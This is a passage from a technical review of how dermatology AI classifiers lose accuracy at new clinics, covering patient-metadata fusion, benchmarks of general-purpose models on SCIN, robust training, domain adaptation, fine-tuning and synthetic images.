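Suppose a feature that responds to irregular pigment has a value of 2. For a 70-year-old patient, the small network might produce a multiplier of 1.5 and an offset of 0.2, which raises the feature to 3.2. For a 20-year-old, it might produce a multiplier of 0.5 and no offset, which lowers the feature to 1. The same pigment then counts for much more in the older patient.

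Attention and FiLM can represent more complicated relationships between inputs than concatenation can. This helps if the relationships are the same everywhere, but a more flexible network can also learn relationships specific to one clinic in more detail.

### Gains measured at home

*Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reported 92.55% accuracy on HAM10000 for a network that concatenates image features with age, sex and body site. The same kind of network reached 88.62% using images alone, which is about 79 fewer correct diagnoses on the 2,014 test images. The average F1-score over the seven classes was also higher with the patient data, at 0.913 compared with 0.864.

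A third network, which used only the patient data, had an accuracy of 11.1%, worse than guessing at random among the seven diagnoses. This could be partly because the team had rebalanced the training data to favour rare diagnoses, while two thirds of the test images show moles. Even so, the result is weak evidence of how much information age, sex and body site contain. The paper gives only one result for each network, so some of the 3.9-point gain may be ordinary variation between training runs.

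All of these scores come from test images taken at the same two sites as the training images. The team did not put images of the same lesion in both sets, but it left external validation to future work. The 3.9-point difference therefore doesn't show whether patient data helps on images from other sites.

Some of the gain from adding patient data may be limited to the clinics that supplied the training images. Over half of HAM10000's moles come from the Viennese mole-monitoring system. If the patients in that series are younger than the dataset's Queensland patients, a network can use age to guess where an image came from, and so whether the lesion is harmless. Using age this way would not help at a third clinic.

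PanDerm's developers found a gain from another kind of extra data, also when testing on data from the same source as the training data. Their camera system measures 32 properties of each lesion, such as its size and colour. The detailed results show that, in 80 test patients with 28 malignant lesions, the screening program found 20 of the cancers from images alone and 25 after the team added a classifier based on the measurements. The program flags a lesion if any part of the program does, so adding a part cannot lower sensitivity. The addition also produced about 1,250 more false alarms among some 30,700 benign lesions.

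### How patient data can add to the shift

The relationship between a patient's age and the chance of cancer depends on who visits a clinic. Suppose clinic A monitors the moles of many healthy young people, while older patients come when something worries them. At clinic B, doctors refer young patients only if a lesion looks dangerous, while older patients come for routine checks. (The clinics and the numbers are invented.)

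| Patients | Malignant at clinic A | Malignant at clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 10 of 500 (2%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| 50 and over | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |
| All | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

A network trained at clinic A learns to multiply the odds of cancer by about 0.11 for patients under 50 and by 2.25 for older patients, if age is otherwise unrelated to how a lesion looks. At clinic B, the correct multipliers would be about 1.31 for the younger group and 0.72 for the older group.

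Consider two patients at clinic B. The lesion of a 35-year-old has a 50% chance of being malignant judging by its appearance alone, and the lesion of a 65-year-old has a 15% chance:

| Patient at clinic B | Image only | With age, as learned at clinic A | Correct for clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 | 50% | 10% | 57% |
| Aged 65 | 15% | 28% | 11% |

With a threshold of 20%, the network that uses age misses the younger patient's probable cancer and flags the older patient's probably harmless lesion. A network that used only the image would get both right. At clinic A, however, using age improves the scores, so the network that fails at clinic B would do better on held-out patients from clinic A.

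Correcting the scores for overall prevalence wouldn't help, because 16% of lesions are malignant at both clinics. The clinic would have to correct for the prevalence in each age group, which requires more local data.

Real clinics differ in this way, as Schrouff and colleagues found when they compared American and Colombian patients. Patient data doesn't prevent large losses of accuracy either. Rikhye's and Shakir's groups both used it in their models, which still lost accuracy on new images.

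### What missing fields do

Clinics also differ in what they record. In the HAM10000 study, the developers replaced missing ages with the median age of the training patients and added an "unknown" category for sex and body site. Both methods are common but can fail in a new clinic.

If a clinic doesn't record age, the first solution assigns every patient the same age. The network then gains nothing from age, and it may do worse than one trained on images alone, because it learned to rely partly on age, which no longer varies.

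The "unknown" category can become a false cue, much like ink or a ruler. Suppose that doctors at the clinic supplying the training data fill in the form more carefully when they suspect cancer, so that body site is missing for 2% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones. The network learns to divide the odds of cancer by ten when the site is missing. At a clinic that never records the site, it would do this for every patient, and a lesion that should score 50% would score 9%. Hiding fields at random during training, regardless of diagnosis, would weaken this cue and teach the network to classify lesions when fields are missing.

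### Three general-purpose models on SCIN

General-purpose AI models accept patient data as text, so nobody has to design a way to combine it with the image. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three cheap to mid-priced models on 78 cases from SCIN. Each model diagnosed every case from the photographs alone, then again with the contributor's age group, sex, skin type, symptoms, body site, how long the problem had lasted, and the contributor's own idea of what kind of condition it was.

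Three dermatologists had already labelled each case. Dolphin and Knowles set aside one of them at a time and measured how well that dermatologist and the models agreed with the other two. The models could give only as many diagnoses as the dermatologist they were standing in for. The table shows agreement in per cent, without and then with patient data:

| Type of agreement | Dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
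|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer that either colleague listed | 74.4 | 68.4 → 64.5 | 56.8 → 64.1 | 55.1 → 53.0 |
| First answer that either colleague listed | 58.1 | 55.1 → 50.6 | 43.2 → 50.0 | 34.2 → 39.3 |
| Any answer that both colleagues listed | 30.8 | 30.8 → 27.3 | 24.8 → 26.1 | 19.2 → 20.5 |
| First answer matches the colleagues' consensus | 28.6 | 29.1 → 25.1 | 21.8 → 22.6 | 17.1 → 22.2 |

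Patient data lowered Gemini's agreement on all four measures and raised Claude's on all four. GPT-4o-mini's agreement fell on one measure and rose on the other three. The paper says in one passage that two of the three models got worse, but its results support this only for Gemini.

Gemini's losses of 3.5 to 4.5 points could be chance, because they amount to only about three of the 78 cases. They are still surprising, because SCIN's dermatologists also used the contributors' answers when they labelled the cases. Giving the models the same answers should have brought them closer to the dermatologists' labels.

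Claude's gain of 7 points on the loosest measure may have come from the patient data leading it to use more standard names for diagnoses, rather than from better diagnoses. Dolphin and Knowles counted a diagnosis as wrong if their software couldn't match its name to one of SCIN's categories, and without patient data this happened to about a tenth of Claude's answers.

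## What else narrows the gap?

Besides multimodal training, researchers have corrected colours, changed the training loss, adapted networks to unlabelled images, fine-tuned them on labelled ones and generated artificial images. Fine-tuning on labelled images from the new clinic has produced some of the largest gains, but it also requires the most from the clinic. Methods that require nothing from the clinic have so far produced only small gains on real skin images.

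### Colour correction and augmentation

A developer can remove differences in lighting with colour correction, also called colour constancy, or train the network to ignore them. The simplest colour correction assumes that a picture's average colour would be grey under white light. If the average red, green and blue values are 180, 120 and 120, the software multiplies red by 0.78 and the other two by 1.17, so that all three average about 140. Skin isn't grey, so this also removes some real colour, such as the redness of an inflamed lesion.

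Colour jitter instead changes the colours of the training images at random, so that the network can't rely on one clinic's lighting. Developers may treat it as an alternative to colour correction. *Dermoscopic Image Analysis for ISIC Challenge 2018* (2018) describes an entry that left out colour jitter because it already used colour correction.

Colour jitter is a form of augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) recommends randomising only the features that vary between sources and are unrelated to the right answer. In its tests, this improved performance on new sources more than generic alterations did. The advice is hard to follow for skin colour, which depends on the lamp but also helps doctors recognise melanoma.

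The altered images must also look realistic. In an earlier version of their background swap, Attia and Mukherjee replaced the skin around each lesion with one flat colour. They concluded that this gave the network a new shortcut instead of removing the old one, so their final version uses skin textures.

Mota and colleagues used augmentation in a pretraining step, which trained a network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image and different features for different lesions. On HAM10000 test images with simulated blur, noise and overexposure, it lost less accuracy than an ordinary network. However, these simulated faults are a much milder change than a move to another clinic.

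### Robust training

Robust training methods divide the training images into groups and try to make the network work equally well on all of them. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) looks for the weights θ that give

min over θ of [ max over g of L(g, θ) ]

where L(g, θ) is the average loss on group g. Suppose one group contains 90% of the images and another 10%. Network A has losses of 0.2 and 1.0 on the two groups, and network B has losses of 0.4 and 0.6. Ordinary training prefers A, whose average loss is 0.28 against 0.42. GroupDRO prefers B, because its worst loss is 0.6 instead of 1.0.

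CORAL (correlation alignment) tries to make features alike across groups. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty = λ × Σ [ ‖μ(a) − μ(b)‖² + ‖C(a) − C(b)‖² ]

The sum runs over pairs of groups a and b, μ is a group's average feature list, C describes how its features vary together, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. CDANN (a conditional adversarial network) has the same aim but uses a second network, trained to predict an image's source from its features. The main network is trained to make that prediction fail.

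Daneshjou and colleagues applied all three methods to DeepDerm's training data. The table shows AUC on the 440 DDI images of the 2021 version, averaged over five training runs for the robust methods:

| Training | All | Types I–II | Types V–VI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| GroupDRO | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| CORAL | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| CDANN | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

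None of the methods narrowed the skin tone gap, and the overall gains were small. On the 656 images of the 2022 version, every overall AUC was 3 or 4 points higher, but the methods ranked in the same order.

Daneshjou and colleagues conclude that the problem is a lack of diverse training data, not the training methods. That is plausible, because no loss function can supply missing images of dark skin, but their experiment did not fairly test whether the methods could improve accuracy on dark skin. The training images had no skin type labels, so the team used each image's source as a stand-in, assuming that skin tones varied between sources. GroupDRO therefore focused on the combination of source and diagnosis where the model did worst, which may not have contained much dark skin.

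The grouping may also have made CORAL less effective. Daneshjou and colleagues formed ten groups from five sources and two diagnoses (benign and malignant), and describe a penalty on differences between all pairs of groups. If they applied the penalty as described, 25 of the 45 pairs compared malignant with benign lesions, and the penalty discouraged the network from telling them apart.

### Adapting to unlabelled images

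A clinic can usually supply pictures more easily than confirmed diagnoses. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses both the labelled training images and the clinic's unlabelled ones. Its loss has two parts:

total loss = diagnosis loss on labelled images + λ × difference between the two sets of features

Unlike the robust training in the DDI test, adaptation lets the network train on the new clinic's pictures. Some adaptation methods, such as CORAL, measure the difference between these and the original training pictures by comparing averages. Others, such as CDANN, use a second network that tries to tell the two sources apart.

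*Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification* (Chamarthi, Maron and colleagues, 2023) was an early benchmark of eight such methods. The labelled data were 4,699 HAM10000 images of moles and melanomas, all on the body of patients over 30. The team adapted a ResNet50 to ten other groups of dermoscopic images and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the average precision as the threshold falls and the network finds more melanomas. Random ranking would score about the proportion of melanomas in each group.

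| Target images | Number | Share of melanomas | No adaptation | Worst to best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, aged 30 or under | 557 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11–0.18 |
| HAM10000, head and neck | 220 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77–0.83 |
| HAM10000, palms and soles | 218 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.47–0.65 |
| Barcelona, over 30, body | 4,639 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Barcelona, aged 30 or under | 879 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.20–0.36 |
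| Barcelona, head and neck | 932 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.78–0.87 |
| Barcelona, palms and soles | 297 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.81–0.86 |
| New York, over 30, body | 1,847 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37–0.47 |
| New York, aged 30 or under | 464 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.13–0.18 |
| New York, head and neck | 292 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69–0.73 |

Three methods that use a second network (DANN, ADDA and BSP) improved the score on all ten groups. DAN, which compares averages, did worst overall. Even the best method left the score low on the main New York group, where the unadapted network had ranked lesions almost at random.

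Six of the 80 results were worse than no adaptation, all among younger patients in HAM10000 and New York. These groups contain only 25 and 37 melanomas, so chance could explain some of the drops. A different mix of diagnoses can also cause these methods to make errors. Suppose half of the labelled images a network trains on are melanomas, but only 4% of the clinic's are. To make the two sets of features match, the network would have to give melanoma features to at least 46% of the clinic's images, even though those images show moles.

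Chamarthi and colleagues also reported the best of 20 training stages in each run, apparently chosen by its score on the target images. A clinic that had no diagnoses for its images couldn't make that choice. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, trained over 80,000 adapted models on brain scans, chest X-rays and eye images, then tried 13 ways of choosing a model without labels. The chosen models fell short of the best available one by 6.4 points of balanced accuracy on average, and by up to 10.6. The shortfall would be larger in practice, because the team used labels to find which method worked best in each test. Labelling a few of the new images reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it.

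*CoFiDA-M* (Sultana, Yap and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, combines adaptation with text-based training. It adapted a network from labelled dermoscopic images to unlabelled clinical photographs. MONET first scored each picture for signs such as ulceration. A "teacher" network used these scores to adjust its image features, and a "student" network learned to reproduce the adjusted features without the scores, so the clinic needs only a picture to make a diagnosis.

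To learn from unlabelled photographs, the teacher network used diagnoses from a slowly updated copy of itself. The copy diagnosed a lightly altered version of each photograph, and the teacher learned to give the same answer on a heavily altered version. Training used only answers with a confidence above 0.95 at first, and above 0.70 later. These thresholds limit the influence of doubtful answers but can't filter out confident mistakes. Sultana and colleagues report better AUC and melanoma sensitivity than earlier methods on six datasets that the network had not trained on.

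### Fine-tuning on labelled images

For their fine-tuning on DDI, Daneshjou and colleagues used about 394 labelled images for training and another 131 to decide when to stop. These are the AUCs before and after:

| Network | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.77 |

Fine-tuning raised the HAM10000 network's AUC by 20 points on dark skin, even though the training set had only about 29 cancers on dark skin. On light skin, AUC rose by only 2 points and remained 18 points below the network's original 0.92. Fine-tuning therefore removed the skin tone gap but left most of the loss on new data. Some of that loss may be impossible to recover, because biopsied lesions are hard to classify.

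The test images came from the same Stanford clinics as the fine-tuning images. The team split the images at random, and because DDI has 656 images of 570 patients, some patients may have had images in both sets. The result suggests what a clinic could gain from labelling its own images, but it doesn't show whether a network fine-tuned at Stanford would do better on dark skin elsewhere.

*DDI-CoCo* repeated the experiment with networks trained on ISIC 2019. These networks did better on lesions that contrasted strongly with the surrounding skin. Fine-tuning narrowed both this gap and the gap between skin tones. The study used the same DDI images, so it doesn't show that the finding holds at another hospital.

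Mota and colleagues tried to get more from a clinic's labelled images by making HAM10000 look like them. Their method, guided tuning, measures the average and spread of the colours in a sample of the new images, then recolours the HAM10000 images to match:

new value = (old value − old average) / old spread × new spread + new average

If HAM10000 has an average redness of 20 and a spread of 4, and the clinic's photographs have 14 and 6, a pixel with a redness of 24 becomes 20. The method also adds a similar amount of blur, then trains on the recoloured images together with the clinic's labelled ones. The table shows accuracy, with the F1-score in brackets:

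| Training | PAD-UFES-20 | DDI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.71 (0.64) | 0.50 (0.53) |
| Fine-tuning with random augmentation | 0.72 (0.71) | 0.58 (0.50) |
| Contrastive pretraining | 0.76 (0.72) | 0.49 (0.30) |
| Guided tuning | 0.83 (0.82) | 0.79 (0.79) |
| Contrastive pretraining and guided tuning | 0.88 (0.84) | 0.79 (0.81) |

Contrastive pretraining alone helped on PAD-UFES-20, but on DDI its F1-score was well below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Guided tuning seems to work very well on both datasets, but its accuracy on DDI was only 2 points higher than the 0.77 the team got when it reproduced Daneshjou and colleagues' simpler method. The test set had about 98 images, so the two methods differed by about two images.

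Guided tuning preserved accuracy on HAM10000 after the network had adapted to PAD-UFES-20, while ordinary training lost it. This matters to a clinic that uses both phones and dermatoscopes. However, as in the Stanford study, the training and test images came from the same collections.

### Synthetic images

Developers can also generate pictures of diseases or skin tones missing from their data. Most recent generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture, often guided by a written description.

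Sagers, Groh and colleagues (2022), in *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models*, ran an early test with OpenAI's DALL·E 2. They trained networks to recognise seven conditions in Fitzpatrick17k, using either only light skin or only dark skin. For three of the conditions, they then added eight real "seed" images from the missing skin types, and finally 32 synthetic variations of those seeds. The table shows accuracy on the missing skin types:

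| Condition, and skin types tested | Test images | No added images | With seeds | With seeds and synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrophilic dermatoses, V–VI | 37 | 24.3% | 59.4% | 67.5% |
| Psoriasis, V–VI | 77 | 75.3% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma, V–VI | 55 | 54.5% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Neutrophilic dermatoses, I–II | 177 | 17.5% | 31.0% | 61.0% |
| Psoriasis, I–II | 337 | 24.9% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
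| Squamous cell carcinoma, I–II | 272 | 27.2% | 34.9% | 57.7% |

On dark skin, most of the improvement came from the eight real images. The synthetic images added only three correct answers for neutrophilic dermatoses, none for psoriasis and four for squamous cell carcinoma. They added much more on light skin.

Losses on other diseases offset some of that gain. After the team added pictures of squamous cell carcinoma on light skin, accuracy on basal cell carcinoma on light skin fell from 66.4% to 30.7%. The network correctly classified about 83 more squamous cell carcinomas than before and about 86 fewer basal cell carcinomas. The added pictures may mainly have made it label more images as squamous cell carcinoma.

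The test images also came from the same two atlases as the training images. Sagers and colleagues acknowledge that DALL·E 2 might have been trained on some of these images, and that Fitzpatrick17k contains very similar pictures. Duplicates of the seed images could therefore have remained in the test set.

In later studies, results depend heavily on which synthetic images developers add. *LesionGen* (Fayyad, Bayasi and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained only on its synthetic images were about as accurate as networks trained on real ones, and did better on the worst-served subgroup. *Doctor Approved* (2025) used expert feedback to train an image generator, and found that the share of synthetic images in the training data strongly affected classifiers' accuracy on real images. A review, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, warns that generators can under-represent dark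 skin and produce images that are unreliable for diagnosis.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) generated 275,472 images and compared ways of selecting among them. On an F-score that favours sensitivity, their method scored about 0.03 higher than random selection for one network, but not for ResNet-50. Both methods selected from synthetic images, so the gain doesn't show how much synthetic images help. The ISIC 2018 test set they used is also only partly external.

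There is less evidence on images from new sources. Kumarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bissoto and colleagues, in which synthetic images helped on out-of-distribution tests but not on standard ones. They also cite a 2026 study in which dermatologists rejected unconvincing synthetic images. Training on the approved ones worked better than training on real images alone. The gain was largest on dark skin, but that subgroup had only seven patients. A generator trained on HAM10000, like Kumarasinghe's, also has no information about another clinic's camera.

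### Cost and evidence compared with multimodal training

| Remedy | What the new clinic supplies | Main result | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Nothing | AUC on DDI up 4 points; skin tone gap unchanged | Groups based on source, not skin type |
| Unsupervised adaptation | Hundreds or thousands of unlabelled images | Precision-recall area up from 0.57 to as much as 0.75 in Barcelona | Training stage apparently chosen using labels |
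| Fine-tuning on DDI | About 525 labelled images | AUC on dark skin up 20 to 24 points | Tested on the same source |
| Synthetic images | Nothing, or a few real images to vary | Gains for some diseases, losses for others | Few tests on new sources |
| Training with written notes | Nothing | Kappa up 0.014 to 0.025 on six external collections | Gains close to the variation between runs |
| Pretraining on several kinds of image | Nothing, or labelled images for fine-tuning | PanDerm led on images from seven outside centres | Variety not separated from scale |
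| Adding photographs and patient data | The same inputs for every patient | PanDerm's accuracy down 5.9 points | The two inputs not tested separately |

Testing on the same source as the training data is less of a weakness for a clinic that plans to label its own images, because the clinic wants to know how the network will do on its own future patients. The external tests of text training are more relevant to a company that sells one classifier to many hospitals, even though the gains were small.

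The methods also differ in who does the work. Developers do the multimodal pretraining, which took about two million images for PanDerm, and many clinics can then reuse the network. Continuing the pretraining of an existing network takes fewer resources, and Sağlam and colleagues did it with unlabelled images from one public archive and a single graphics card. Fine-tuning needs little computation, but each new clinic has to supply biopsy results or dermatologists' time. A clinic with very few labelled cases could start by recalibrating the scores, or fit a new final layer on about ten images per category, as Kunwor and colleagues did.

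Multimodal pretraining can also help classifiers reach higher accuracy with the same number of labelled images, since DermLIP outperformed the image-only network it started from by a larger margin when labels were scarce. Choosing cases of under-represented conditions, as Rikhye and colleagues did, can have the same effect.

None of these studies compares multimodal training with fine-tuning on the same network and the same new hospital. A direct test could take two networks pretrained on the same images, one with text and one without, and fine-tune each on 0, 70 and 400 labelled images from a new hospital. Testing them on that hospital's other patients would show how many labelled images the text replaces, and testing them at a third hospital would show whether the benefits of text or fine-tuning carry over.
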